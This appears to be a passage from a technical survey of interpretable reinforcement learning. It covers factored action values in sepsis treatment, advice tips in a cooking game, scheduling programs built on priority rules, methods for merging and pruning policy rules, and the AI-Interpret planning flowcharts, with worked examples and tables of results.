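| | True values (β = −1.5) | Closest sum | True values (β = −3) | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | **0.75** |
| Either drug alone | **1** | 0.625 | **1** | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.5 | **0.875** | −1 | −0.25 |

With β = −1.5, choosing by the sum means giving both drugs, although one alone would be better. With β = −3, the combination does real harm, and choosing by the sum means giving neither. Giving exactly one drug is best in both cases, but the sum can't lead to that choice. The two drugs have the same estimated effect, so both are given if it is positive and neither is given if it is negative.

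Real medical records make this more dangerous, because doctors avoid combinations they know are harmful. If no patient in the records received both drugs, the sum fits the other three values perfectly and predicts 1 + α for the combination, however harmful it is. Tang and colleagues warn that their method could recommend dangerous combinations in this way. For their hospital experiment, they used a learning algorithm that avoids treatments rarely seen in the data.

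The same thing can happen with advice. "Give drug A" and "give drug B" can each be an improvement for doctors who currently give neither, but following both can harm the patient.

### The sepsis experiments

Tang and colleagues first tried the sum on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, the program could give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, which makes eight combinations. The independence conditions held only partly, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure. The researchers compared the sum with a program that learned a separate value for each combination, and trained each ten times on every set of simulated records.

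When treatments in the records were chosen at random, the sum did better than the program with separate values if there were fewer than 5,000 patient histories. Its advantage shrank with more data, and eventually the program with separate values did better. More data makes estimates less noisy, but it doesn't remove the error from ignoring interactions. The sum had its clearest advantage when the records never contained the best treatment. In that case, the program with separate values did poorly even with many histories, while the sum could be used to estimate the effect of an unseen combination from its parts.

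The second test used records of 19,287 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the program chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors. The two are reasonable to split because they raise blood pressure by different mechanisms. When the program learned a separate value for each combination of levels, it almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid. When it added a value for the fluid to a value for the vasopressors, it did so more often, as the clinicians did.

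The policy based on the sum had an estimated value of 91.6, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians' own treatment, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives for 48 hours. The difference is smaller than the standard error of the policy's estimate (2.1). Nobody treated a patient according to the policy, and the estimate rests on the equivalent of only about 178 patients. The hospital results therefore don't show that the policy would save lives, and Tang and colleagues say such methods need further investigation with clinicians before anyone uses them.

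### Clashes in the kitchen

In the kitchen, two rules can also assign the same subtask to different workers. Suppose weak players often let the server cook burger 1. The rules "assign the cooking of burger 1 to the chef" and "assign the cooking of burger 1 to the sous-chef" can then both score well, since either worker would be faster than the server, but nobody can follow both. The score doesn't reflect this conflict because it compares each rule with what the players did, not with other rules. Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem by showing players only one tip, but anyone presenting the top five rules together has to check them for conflicts.

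Waiting is harder to deal with. Suppose two burgers are ready to cook, the chef and the server are free, and the sous-chef is busy. Going by the published times alone, the chef can cook both burgers one after the other in eight ticks. If the server cooks the second one, finishing both takes 12. Giving both to the chef is therefore the better plan, but it requires the server to stand idle.

None of the 36 rules can tell a player to leave a worker idle, because each one assigns a subtask to somebody. The rule that gives burger 2 to the chef doesn't help in time, because the chef has just started on burger 1 and a player who wants to keep everyone busy will hand burger 2 to the server before the chef is free. Yet the best play in the full kitchen includes a well-timed wait. The first group of players could recommend waiting because the list they voted on included tips from outside the program's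 search. Of those who had played only the full kitchen, 28% chose "Strategically leave some workers idle", more than chose any other tip.

### Deciding in sequence or keeping pairs together

One remedy is to decide about the components in a fixed order and let each decision depend on the earlier ones. With two components, the program first gives each option for a₁ the value it would have if the best a₂ followed:

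$$q_1(s,a_1)=\max_{a_2}Q(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Once it has chosen a₁, it picks the a₂ with the highest Q(s, a₁, a₂). If the Q-values are accurate, this always finds the best joint action. For the drugs that are safe only when given separately, the result is "give drug A, and if you have given drug A, withhold drug B". In the kitchen, no two workers can claim the same burger, because the first claim removes it from the list. Choosing in sequence also allows rules such as "if the chef is about to cook both burgers, leave the server idle".

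This suits the kitchen game, since players already make their assignments one at a time. But the rules get longer, because a rule about the server now needs conditions about the chef. Someone also has to choose the order of the assignments. Tang and colleagues note that an earlier method by Metz and colleagues, which predicts values for one component after another, also needs an order fixed in advance.

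Another remedy is to split everything except the pairs that interact. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a correction R to the sum:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{d=1}^{D}q_d(s,a_d)+R(\mathbf{a})$$

The correction can be limited to interactions between two or three components, and the learning algorithm can penalise large corrections so that it uses them sparingly. In the kitchen, adding one value for every pair of assignments would raise the number of values from 13 for the plain sum to 49, compared with 73 for all joint actions. It would make sense for the advice to state only the largest corrections as extra rules, such as "never give these two drugs together".

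As written, R depends on the combination of actions but not on the state. This works for drugs that always clash. In the kitchen, though, whether the server should wait while the chef cooks depends on how many burgers are left, so the correction would have to depend on the state too.

### One tree per worker

A third approach gives every worker a separate decision tree. It comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act at the same time and each has its own policy. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to this setting.

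The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent while expert policies control all the others. This works if only one agent needs a readable policy, or if the agents don't need to coordinate. Otherwise, each tree trains with expert teammates but then runs alongside other small trees, which make different mistakes from the experts.

MAVIPER trains the trees together. It follows VIPER's steps with all the current trees performing the task as a team, and makes three further changes:

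- When it weights a state by the cost of an agent's worst action, it averages that cost over what the others might do.
- It grows the trees in turn, one level at a time.
- Before adding questions to a tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each training state, and discards states in which too few trees would match their experts.

The last change is needed because one agent's correct move may help little if the other agents choose wrong ones. It fits the trees mainly to plans that the whole team can carry out, and ignores states where small trees can't produce coordinated moves.

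Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in three simple simulated worlds, with trees at most six levels deep. In one world, two defenders have to cover two targets at once to keep an adversary from reaching the real one. MAVIPER's trees coordinated better than IVIPER's in all three.

The trees are for agents that act separately, so they are less suitable for a player who runs the whole kitchen. Each agent chooses without seeing what the others are choosing, so two trees can send two workers to the same burger. A tree with six levels can also have 64 endpoints, and the player would need a tree for each of the three workers.

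### Ranking the candidates

Factories have long handled such choices with *priority rules*, also known as dispatching rules. When a machine becomes free, the rule ranks the waiting jobs, often by "shortest next step first", and the machine takes the top one. Two machines can't take the same job because a job leaves the list as soon as it is taken. The rule can also cover every job in one sentence because it refers to a property of the jobs instead of naming them.

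In the standard job shop problem, each step belongs to a particular machine, so a priority rule only has to decide which step goes first. In the kitchen, it would have to rank pairs of workers and subtasks. An ordinary ranking would assign the server to cook whenever cooking was the only work available, but a different one could let the server wait, for instance "give each burger to whoever would finish cooking it first, even if they are still busy". If the chef needs two more ticks to finish a burger, the chef would finish the next one in six ticks and the server in 12, so the server waits. This rule may not give the best schedule.

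No single priority rule works well everywhere, so researchers have trained programs to switch between them. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present a method called ProRL, which writes the switching policy as a short if-else program. It chooses among five priority rules: first come first served, shortest next step, most steps remaining, most work remaining, and fewest steps remaining. One of its programs is:

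```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    fewest steps remaining first
else:
    shortest next step first
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of steps that are available. LD, JD and ST measure unevenness as the difference between the largest and smallest values, expressed as a fraction of the largest. LD covers the load on each machine, JD the work remaining in each job, and ST the lengths of the unscheduled steps.

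ProRL searches for a program instead of copying an expert. It starts with a random program and makes several variants by replacing a branch or swapping one priority rule for another. For each variant, it tunes the weights by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the weights affect the result and uses it to choose the next weights to try. It keeps the best program and repeats the process. Hu and colleagues limited the programs to a depth of four.

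They tested ProRL on public collections of scheduling problems. The table shows how much longer its schedules were than the best known ones, averaged over problems of three sizes from one of these collections. An episode is one complete attempt at scheduling all the jobs.

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single priority rule for each problem | 17.71% | 15.48% | 7.74% |
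| Neural network that switches between the same rules | 16.96% | 13.95% | 7.06% |
| ProRL, 100 episodes | 13.57% | 9.95% | 4.19% |
| ProRL, 10,000 episodes | 9.14% | 5.81% | 1.02% |
| Best neural scheduler that does not use priority rules | 6.50% | 2.70% | 1.70% |
| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.02% | 0.00% | 3.90% |

The readable programs did better than the neural network that switched between the same rules, so readability did not reduce performance in this comparison. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. The network therefore has difficulty estimating the value of earlier states, whereas ProRL only compares finished schedules. The conventional solver does far better than ProRL on the smaller problems, but ProRL does better on the largest.

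However, Hu and colleagues trained a new program for each problem and tested it on that same problem. Their results show that a short program can schedule a known set of jobs well, but they don't show that the same program would work on next week's orders.

The programs are also easier to inspect than to follow. For example, when LD is 0.5, AM 0.3, AO 0.2, JD 0.6 and ST 0.9, the first condition comes to −0.78 and the second to −0.34, so the program chooses the shortest next step. A person would need ten multiplications to work this out. Hu and colleagues used ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program in plain language and left studies with people to future work.

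Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems*, keep the priority rules readable but use a neural network to switch between them. Their system first removes every assignment that the constraints forbid, so a priority rule is not penalized for selecting an impossible one. It outperformed fixed priority rules and recent neural schedulers on standard problems. An operator can see that a job went first because it was the shortest, but not why the network selected the shortest-job rule at that moment.

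Lassoued and colleagues also varied how long the network had to keep a priority rule before switching, from one step to the whole schedule. At the longest setting, the operator has only one rule to follow.

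## Merging rules by dropping conditions

The full kitchen has 36 rules of the form "assign the cooking of burger 1 to the chef". Bastani and colleagues *merged* rules so that players could remember them, replacing several rules with one that drops the conditions in which the originals differ. The rules for having the chef cook burger 1 and burger 2 differ only in the burger number, so the merged rule omits it.

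### From 36 rules to nine quotas

The program puts two rules in the same group if they name the same subtask and the same worker. Three subtasks and three workers make nine groups, and each group can hold up to four rules, one for each burger. The program then counts the different burgers in the group. If a group contains the rules for having the chef cook burger 1 and burger 2, it becomes this tip:

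> Assign cooking to the chef 2 times.

The score of the tip is the sum of its members' scores, and the tip with the highest sum wins.

If all 36 rules were grouped, every group would contain four burgers and every tip would end in "4 times". The program must therefore discard some rules before it counts. Bastani and colleagues do not say where this happens, but it could be in the filter that removes rules that disagree with the expert. If the expert always has the server cook burgers 2 and 3, the filter removes the rules for burgers 1 and 4, and the count is two.

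The number in the tip is therefore a count of surviving rules, which may differ from the number of times the expert does the job. Suppose the expert has the server cook two burgers in every round but varies which two. Each of the four rules is then right about half the time, so small differences decide how many pass. The program's second-best tip for the understaffed kitchen, which players never saw, was "Sous-chef should plate once". This is wrong because each worker plates two burgers in the best play. The counting may have caused the error, or the expert network may have been less than optimal.

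Adding up the scores also needs care. A single rule's score includes the Q-values of all the logged moves that the rule doesn't change. This doesn't matter when comparing single rules, because that part is nearly the same for all of them, but the total for a group of three rules includes it three times. In the kitchen, Q-values are negative. If the logged moves total −1,000 and each of three rules saves ten ticks, their scores add up to −2,970, which is worse than the −999 of a lone rule that saves one tick. The sum makes sense only if it adds up the ticks saved, which gives 30 for the group and one for the lone rule. Bastani and colleagues presumably did this, although their description doesn't make it clear.

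Even a sum of savings can be too high. Suppose a player has the chef plate a burger while burgers 1 and 2 are waiting to be cooked, and the chef could save two ticks by cooking either of them. Both rules get credit for two ticks, so the group gets four, even though the chef can start only one burger at that moment.

### What a quota leaves out

The merged tip leaves out which burger to cook, when to cook it and in what situation. Omitting the burger's number does little harm because the burgers are identical, but omitting the timing matters more. In the understaffed kitchen, the server's first three jobs must be chopping, cooking and cooking again. A player can follow the tip "Server should cook twice" and still not start the server's first burger until tick 12. The server needs 12 ticks per burger, so the second one can't be ready before tick 36, while a perfect player finishes the whole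 round in 34 ticks.

Some players noticed that the tip left out when to act. In the post-game survey, quoted in an earlier version of Bastani and colleagues' study, one player given the tip "Server should cook once" complained that "it does not specify when the server should cook".

A quota also no longer depends only on the current state, because the state of the kitchen doesn't include who did the completed work. Two rounds can be in the same state even though the server has cooked twice in one and never in the other. The quota requires different moves in these two rounds, so the player has to keep count. The predicted saving applies to the narrower rules behind the tip, not to the tip as worded for players.

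The quota does add some information that the narrower rules lack. A player will read "twice" as "no more than twice", while the original rules set no upper limit. With four burgers and two workers, a quota for one worker also fixes the other's share, so "Server should cook once" is equivalent to "Sous-chef should cook three times", as Bastani and colleagues point out.

Bastani and colleagues' winning tip for the full kitchen, "Chef should never plate", cannot come from the procedure as they describe it. A group with no rules in it has no score and can't win, so the lowest possible count is one. The third-best tip for the same kitchen, "Server should skip chopping once", raises the same problem. They treat "Chef should not plate" as a tip in the standard format but don't explain how the program counts or scores a prohibition. Scoring a prohibition is hard for the same reason as scoring a single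 assignment, because the program needs information about what the chef does instead and who plates the burger.

A prohibition loses less in merging than other quotas do. "Never" applies to every burger at every moment, so the dropped conditions would have added nothing. The player doesn't have to count, and the tip is again a rule for a state, because it applies whenever the player could give plating to the chef.

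Several quotas together could restore some of the lost detail. In the understaffed kitchen, "the server chops once, cooks twice and plates twice" fixes both workers' shares of all the work. But in the pilot studies, players could not use combinations of tips. This finding helped decide the form of the advice in the main experiment, but Bastani and colleagues report it in an endnote, with no numbers. We don't know how many players took part or how often they followed the tips. We also don't know which tips they received together, including whether they failed with as few as two and whether the tips were quotas or the original if-then rules.

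### Merging without changing a decision

The kitchen program's merging changes what the rules prescribe. It is also possible to merge rules so that every decision stays the same. Suppose the can-collecting robot knows whether it is day or evening, as well as whether its battery is low and the office is crowded. Its expert policy is this invented table:

| Row | Battery | Office | Time | Expert's action |
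|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Crowded | Day | Recharge |
| 2 | Low | Crowded | Evening | Recharge |
| 3 | Low | Empty | Day | Recharge |
| 4 | Low | Empty | Evening | Recharge |
| 5 | High | Crowded | Day | Wait |
| 6 | High | Crowded | Evening | Wait |
| 7 | High | Empty | Day | Search |
| 8 | High | Empty | Evening | Recharge |

Boolean minimisation shortens such a table. The usual method, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, works like this:

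1. Find two rows that have the same action and differ in exactly one condition.
2. Replace them with a row that drops this condition.
3. Repeat with the shortened rows until no pair is left.
4. Choose the smallest set of the resulting rules that covers every original row.

Rows 1 and 2 become "low and crowded", rows 3 and 4 become "low and empty", and these two become "low". Rows 5 and 6 become "high and crowded". Row 8 can join row 4, even though row 4 has already merged with row 3, and the result is "empty and evening". Row 7 has no partner. This leaves four rules:

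> - If the battery is low, recharge.
> - If the office is empty and it is evening, recharge.
> - If the battery is high and the office is crowded, wait.
> - If the battery is high, the office is empty and it is day, search.

The table had eight rules with 24 conditions, and the new version has four rules with eight. The robot behaves exactly as before.

Hayes and Shah applied Boolean minimisation to robot policies in 2017, in a method called Autonomous Policy Explanation. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues tested it against their own method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) and describe its limits. One is that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions. A table with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million rows.

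The other limit comes from the table. The learned policies in their tests respond to continuous measurements, such as speed, but the table records each one only as "low" or "high". States that need different actions can then end up in the same row, and even exact minimisation can't separate them again. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car out of a valley, the method produced no explanation. Every combination of lows and highs had occurred, so the only possible answer to when the program takes a certain action was "in any state". In a simulated moon landing, the explanations had 57 alternative conditions on average, and rules built from them matched the original policy's action only 43% of the time.

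### Choosing among equally good actions

Row 8 of the robot's table keeps the time of day in the policy. Suppose that in the evening the robot's shift is about to end and an empty office has no cans left. Searching and recharging are then equally good in row 8, and the expert just happens to recharge. If the program chooses searching instead, rows 7 and 8 merge and the time of day disappears:

> - If the battery is low, recharge.
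> - If the battery is high and the office is crowded, wait.
> - If the battery is high and the office is empty, search.

As a decision tree, the exact version needs four endpoints and this one needs three.

To do this, a program needs to know every acceptable action in a state, not just the one the expert takes. With Q-values, the set of acceptable actions is

$$A_\varepsilon(s)=\{a : V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le\varepsilon\}$$

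If ε is zero, the set contains only actions tied for best, so the simpler policy loses nothing, by the performance-difference lemma. If ε is larger, the policy loses at most ε per step, or Tε over a task with T steps.

The program still has to choose an action from each of these sets so that many states share the same action. A simple way is to prefer the action that is acceptable in the most states. The tools dtControl and dtControl 2.0, which turn controllers into decision trees, can use this strategy when a controller permits several actions in a state. In the kitchen, where there are 24 equivalent ways to set all three workers chopping, the program would always pick the same one, so the advice would need to describe only one opening.

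### Merging rules whose actions are similar

Approximate merging goes further and accepts some worse decisions. The robot's policy could shrink to "if the battery is low, recharge; otherwise, search":

| Merging | Rules | Conditions | Rows with a changed action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Exact | 4 | 8 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Choice among equally good actions | 3 | 5 | 1 | Unchanged |
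| Approximate | 2 | 2 | 3 | Lower |

How much lower depends on how often the office is crowded and on the penalty for searching there. Approximate methods differ mainly in how they decide which changes to accept.

One criterion is how much the action changes. It suits tasks where the action is a quantity, such as how hard to push. Exact merging rarely helps there, because two states seldom call for exactly the same push. For such tasks, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) starts with a decision tree that imitates the expert. Each question compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. Each endpoint covers one region of the possible states and has a linear formula for the action.

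The program then takes two neighbouring regions and fits a single formula to both. It can merge them if the formula passes any one of three tests:

- The mean squared error over the combined region is below a fixed limit.
- The error in each of the two regions is below that limit.
- The error in each region is less than 5% higher than with its own formula.

When no more regions can merge, the program simplifies their conditions with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. For instance, if a merged region combines "A and B" with "A and not B", its condition becomes "A".

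For the car in the valley, the policy reduces to two rules. One sets the push to 0.8x + 0.4 if at least one of three conditions holds, and the other sets it to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 if none does. Here x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Over that range, the first formula is always positive and pushes the car forwards, while the second is always negative and pushes it back. These two rules perform as well as the original network.

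Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also ran the method without merging on two tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and making a jointed swimmer move forward. Size counts the conditions and the numbers in the rules, and reward is a percentage of what the original network earned:

| Task and depth of tree | Size without merging | Size with merging | Reward without merging | Reward with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
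| Pendulum, depth 3 | 69 | 59 | 90% | 92% |
| Pendulum, depth 4 | 130 | 92 | 92% | 92% |
| Swimmer, depth 2 | 78 | 62 | 89% | 90% |
| Swimmer, depth 3 | 155 | 120 | 91% | 92% |

Merging made the rules 14% to 29% smaller without reducing reward. Even so, rules of size 59 are too large for anyone to apply in their head while balancing a pendulum. On the hardest of the nine tasks tested, controlling a simulated running animal, the best version had a size of about 3,200 and earned 84% of the network's reward.

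### Merging by frequency

Terra and colleagues merge rules based on the most frequent states. Their program answers questions such as "When will you do this?" in plain language and then converts the answers into rules. It takes all recorded states in which the expert chose a certain action, reduces each measurement to a few levels and groups similar states into clusters. In each cluster, it keeps only the most frequent states, adding them until they make up a set share of the cluster, such as 70%. The rule includes only the conditions that all the kept states share.

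If the robot's frequent waiting states are "high, crowded, day" and "high, crowded, evening", the rule becomes "high and crowded", as in exact merging. But the method can also cover combinations that never occurred. If a cluster contains "crowded, day" and "empty, evening", the program drops both conditions because both vary. The rule then also applies in an empty office during the day, where the expert may do something else. When rules for several actions apply at once, the program adds up the weights for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The weight that worked best was the share of cases in which the expert took that action under the same condition, in effect a majority vote.

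Across Terra and colleagues' tasks, ignoring the rarer states improved fidelity. With a threshold of 70%, the rules matched the expert's action 67% of the time, compared with 63% when the program used every state. The researchers conclude that infrequent states are most likely outliers. Fidelity can't establish this, because rare states have little effect on it even when they are important. Reward is better evidence, and rules that ignored rare states also earned slightly more of it on average, so the rare states were probably not critical in these tasks.

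In a telecommunications task, higher fidelity again did not mean higher return. The expert policy, which adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas, earned a total reward of 11.08 over 20 steps. Rules with six levels per measurement matched its actions 80% of the time and earned 10.10, while rules with two levels matched 70% and earned 10.88.

Some ways of pruning a decision tree also follow the majority. Ringer and Tokic tested one that removes the questions below a point in the tree if nearly all the training examples there have the same action. It measures the mixture of actions as

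$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of examples with action k. If 99% of the examples say "search" and 1% say "wait", the result is about 0.02, close to the zero of a pure group. The program then replaces the whole branch with "search".

### Running the policy after every edit

Ringer and Tokic got better results on most tasks with a method that measures the return after each change. It starts with a tree of up to 1,024 endpoints that imitates a neural network. It runs this tree, counts how often it uses each part, removes a batch of the least-used parts and runs the shortened tree. If the return has fallen too far, it undoes the change, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the parts that the tree needs. After each successful edit, it also does an exact merge by deleting any question whose two answers lead to the same action.

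Two limits define "too far". One is the largest drop allowed in a single step, and the other is a floor for the return as a whole. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, a step may cost 10 and the floor is 160. The first edit must leave at least 190 points. If it leaves exactly 190, the next must leave at least 180, and no later edit may take the return below 160. (The pseudocode in the appendix takes the lower of the two limits where the formula in the text takes the higher. With that version, the floor would never stop the decline.)

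In a pole-balancing task, the method's last step cut the tree from eight endpoints to six and kept its performance. The moon landing went less smoothly:

| Endpoints | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 90% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 endpoints did better than the one with 116, even though the program removed more parts to make it. Overfitting may explain some of this, since pruning can remove branches that fit chance patterns in the training data. But landing scores also vary so much that test results can easily be wrong about whether an edit is harmful. With a standard deviation of 100 points, it takes 400 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to five points.

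### A rare exception with a large cost

Suppose the can-collecting robot's logs contain 1,000 decisions from 100 runs. In five of the runs, the door to the stairwell is open once, and the expert waits until somebody closes it. If the robot searched instead, it would fall down the stairs and lose 100 points. In 200 other decisions, the office is crowded, and searching there instead of waiting would lose half a point. A program that has to drop one of the two conditions faces this choice:

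| Condition dropped | Decisions changed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stairwell door is open | 5 | 500 |
| Office is crowded | 200 | 100 |

Merging rules by frequency drops the door condition first. The simplified policy still matches the expert in 99.5% of the logged decisions, so measuring its fidelity would not reveal the problem.

Exact merging keeps the door condition, because waiting and searching are different actions. Choosing among equally good actions also keeps it, because searching near an open stairwell is not acceptable. Both methods can do this only if the table has a condition for the door and the logs include at least one open door.

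In the method of Terra and colleagues, whether the open-door exception survives depends on which action the expert takes. If the robot had an emergency stop that it used only for open doors, every recorded state for that action would have an open door, and the exception would survive. But the robot waits when a door is open, and it also waits in a crowded office. If the five open-door states are clustered with many crowded ones, they fall below the threshold. The program then has no rule for an open door and uses the rule with the most similar condition, which could be the one for searching an empty office.

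Before building their tree, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cluster the logged states and draw training examples equally from all clusters, so a rare situation that has its own cluster counts as much as a common one. With five clusters instead of 15, their depth-3 rules for the pendulum earned 68% of the network's reward instead of 92%. But the merging tests measure the average error in the action, not how much the errors reduce the reward, and a few large errors may barely change that average. Suppose 990 examples have a squared error of 0.01, and in the other ten the merged formula pushes with full force in the opposite direction to the network. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is a squared error of 4. The average is about 0.05, below the limit of 0.1 that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used for the swimmer, so the two regions can still be merged.

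Only the method that re-runs the policy directly measures how dropping a condition affects the return. Since it removes the least-used parts first, it will try to remove the question about the door almost at once. Ringer and Tokic added the check on returns because some rarely used parts were crucial. But the check works only if the door is open during a test. If this happens in 5% of runs, the chance that it never happens in 20 test runs is 36%. If it happens once in the 20 runs, the average return falls by five points. The program will detect that drop only if its tolerance is smaller than five points and the returns don't vary much for other reasons.

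A final test of the finished rules has the same weakness. Terra and colleagues used ten runs for each set of rules, which would miss such a door 60% of the time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each set, which would almost certainly include it.

A program could also add up the loss V\* − Q\* over every decision a merger changes. This gives 500 points for the door and 100 for the crowd, without any new runs. The kitchen program values moves this way, but its filter for rare rules would discard a rule about the door before merging began, because the rule applies in far fewer than 10% of states. As with players' mistakes in the kitchen, the expert's runs contain no example from which to estimate this loss. Someone who suspects such an exception can put the simulated robot in front of the open door, make it search and record what happens.

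## Leaving out decisions that a short rule cannot describe

Merging shortens advice without changing which decisions it applies to. Another way to shorten advice is to leave some decisions out. The *coverage* of a rule is the share of encountered states in which it gives an action, and its accuracy is the share of those states in which the action is right. Suppose the can-collecting robot makes 1,000 decisions: 100 on a low battery, 200 on a high battery in a crowded office and 700 on a high battery in an empty one.

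| Advice | Coverage | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| If the battery is low, recharge | 10% | 100% |
| Always search | 100% | 70% |
| The three-line rule list | 100% | 100% |

The first rule is never wrong, but it gives an operator no help with 900 of the 1,000 decisions.

A full policy, such as a tree from VIPER, has complete coverage, while a single tip may have very little. A flowchart fitted to most of an expert's behaviour usually has complete coverage too. The program ignores the expert's decisions in some states while it builds the flowchart. The finished flowchart still gives an answer in those states, but the answer is less likely to be right.

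### How AI-Interpret chooses what to ignore

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, built such flowcharts with a program called AI-Interpret. They tested it on a game in which a monkey climbs a tree with three branches. Each branch has one node on the first level, one on the second and two on the third, so the tree has 12 nodes and six paths. Every node hides a gain or a loss. The player can uncover any node for one point, then sends the monkey up one path and receives the gains and losses along it.

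The policy in this game concerns planning. Its actions are clicks on nodes and the decision to stop clicking, and its state is what the player has uncovered so far. Each node is either covered or shows one of four values, so there are 5¹² states, about 244 million. (The article gives 4¹², which leaves out the covered nodes.) The researchers computed the optimal policy by dynamic programming and used it as the expert. AI-Interpret then works like this:

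1. Run the expert 64 times and record every state with the action the expert took.
2. Turn each record into a list of yes-or-no answers to *predicates*, which are tests of a state and a possible click, such as "this node is on the highest level among the covered ones". The researchers wrote 41 basic predicates, and a grammar combined them into 14,206.
3. Group records with similar answers into clusters and discard any cluster with less than 2.5% of the records. Rank the others by their size and by how well a formula can describe them.
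4. Search for formulas that are true of the expert's clicks and false of clicks the expert considers worse.
5. Play 100,000 rounds with each formula, choosing at random among the clicks it allows. Of the formulas that earn nearly as much as the best one, pick the one with the fewest predicates.
6. If it earns at least 70% of the expert's average reward, stop. Otherwise, delete the lowest-ranked cluster and return to step 4.

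The formulas have the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", with at most five predicates in each bracket. The program finds them by fitting decision trees to the good and bad clicks and turning every path that ends in "yes" into one bracket. This part comes from an earlier method, Logical Program Policies, which tries to explain all the records at once. A single decision that the predicates can't describe can make that method fail. AI-Interpret drops such decisions one cluster at a time and reports failure only when no clusters are left.

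The researchers turn a formula into a flowchart by drawing it as a tree of questions and translating the predicates into everyday language by hand. The player picks a node, answers the questions about it and arrives at "Click it" or "Don't click it". When every node leads to "Don't click it", the player moves the monkey.

### A flowchart with two questions

In one version of the game, the values grow with height. The first level hides 2 or 4 points, the second 4 or 8 and the third 24 or 48, each as a gain or a loss with equal probability. The formula for this version uses two predicates, which in words amount to this:

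```
Was the last value you uncovered a 48?
|-- yes: don't click it
|-- no:  Is this node on the highest level
         among the covered nodes?
         |-- yes: click it
         |-- no:  don't click it
```

A player who follows the rule uncovers the top nodes one by one and stops when one shows 48. This earns 39.17 points per round on average, compared with 39.97 for the optimal policy.

Part of the missing 0.8 points comes from rounds in which none of the six top nodes hides a 48, which happens with probability (3/4)⁶, or about 18%. The highest covered nodes are then on the second level, so a player following the flowchart goes on to uncover all six remaining nodes. The player loses six points for those clicks and gains only about three from a better choice of path. Calculating the expected score with these extra clicks gives exactly the published 39.17, while stopping after the top level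 would give 39.68, so the player would do better to ignore the flowchart in this situation.

Skirzyński and colleagues produced two more flowcharts. When the large values are at the bottom, the advice is to uncover the three lowest nodes and go. Following it earns 94% of the optimal score. When all levels have the same range of values, the flowchart is more complicated, and following it earns 75%.

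### Does it matter which records the program drops?

The researchers compared AI-Interpret with Logical Program Policies, which has to use every record, and with a version that drops records at random. They ran each method ten times on 12 problems.

| Method | Runs that found a formula | Average share of the expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 26 of 120 | 19.5% |
| Random records dropped | 40 of 120 | 31.1% |
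| AI-Interpret | 120 of 120 | 87.3% |

Failed runs count as zero in the last column. In their successful runs, which were mostly on the easiest problems, the two simpler methods earned 90% and 93%. The clusters therefore helped AI-Interpret find a formula, but there is no sign that they made the formulas better.

On average, AI-Interpret based its formula on 59% of the records, a figure the researchers call *support*. Support describes the data used to build the flowchart, not the flowchart's coverage, which is complete.

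### Do the flowcharts help people?

In three experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues gave some players a flowchart and let others plan by themselves for ten rounds. Agreement is the share of a player's clicks that fit the flowchart, with missing clicks counted as errors. The score is the expected reward from the best path the player uncovered, minus the cost of the clicks. The table gives medians for players without and with the flowchart. The last column, calculated from the published rank statistics, gives the chance that a randomly chosen flowchart user outscored a randomly chosen player without one.

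| Largest values | Players without, with | Agreement | Score | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 78, 79 | 47%, 74% | 33.25, 36.80 | 66% |
| At the bottom | 70, 76 | 45%, 66% | 22.85, 24.45 | 55% |
| Same on all levels | 60, 59 | 34%, 54% | 4.00, 6.20 | 69% |

The difference in score for the second version could be due to chance. People already tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right strategy in that version, so the flowchart had little to correct.

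The groups also had different incentives. The researchers paid players without a flowchart for their points, but told the others to follow the flowchart and paid them for doing so. The results show that many people could follow the flowchart and that following it improved their play, but not that anyone would choose to follow it.

A fourth experiment, with 440 players and all three versions of the game, compared flowcharts with training by feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been on the best path, and had to wait if it hadn't. The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback. Players with flowcharts did better in two versions, but there was no clear difference in the version with the largest values at the bottom.

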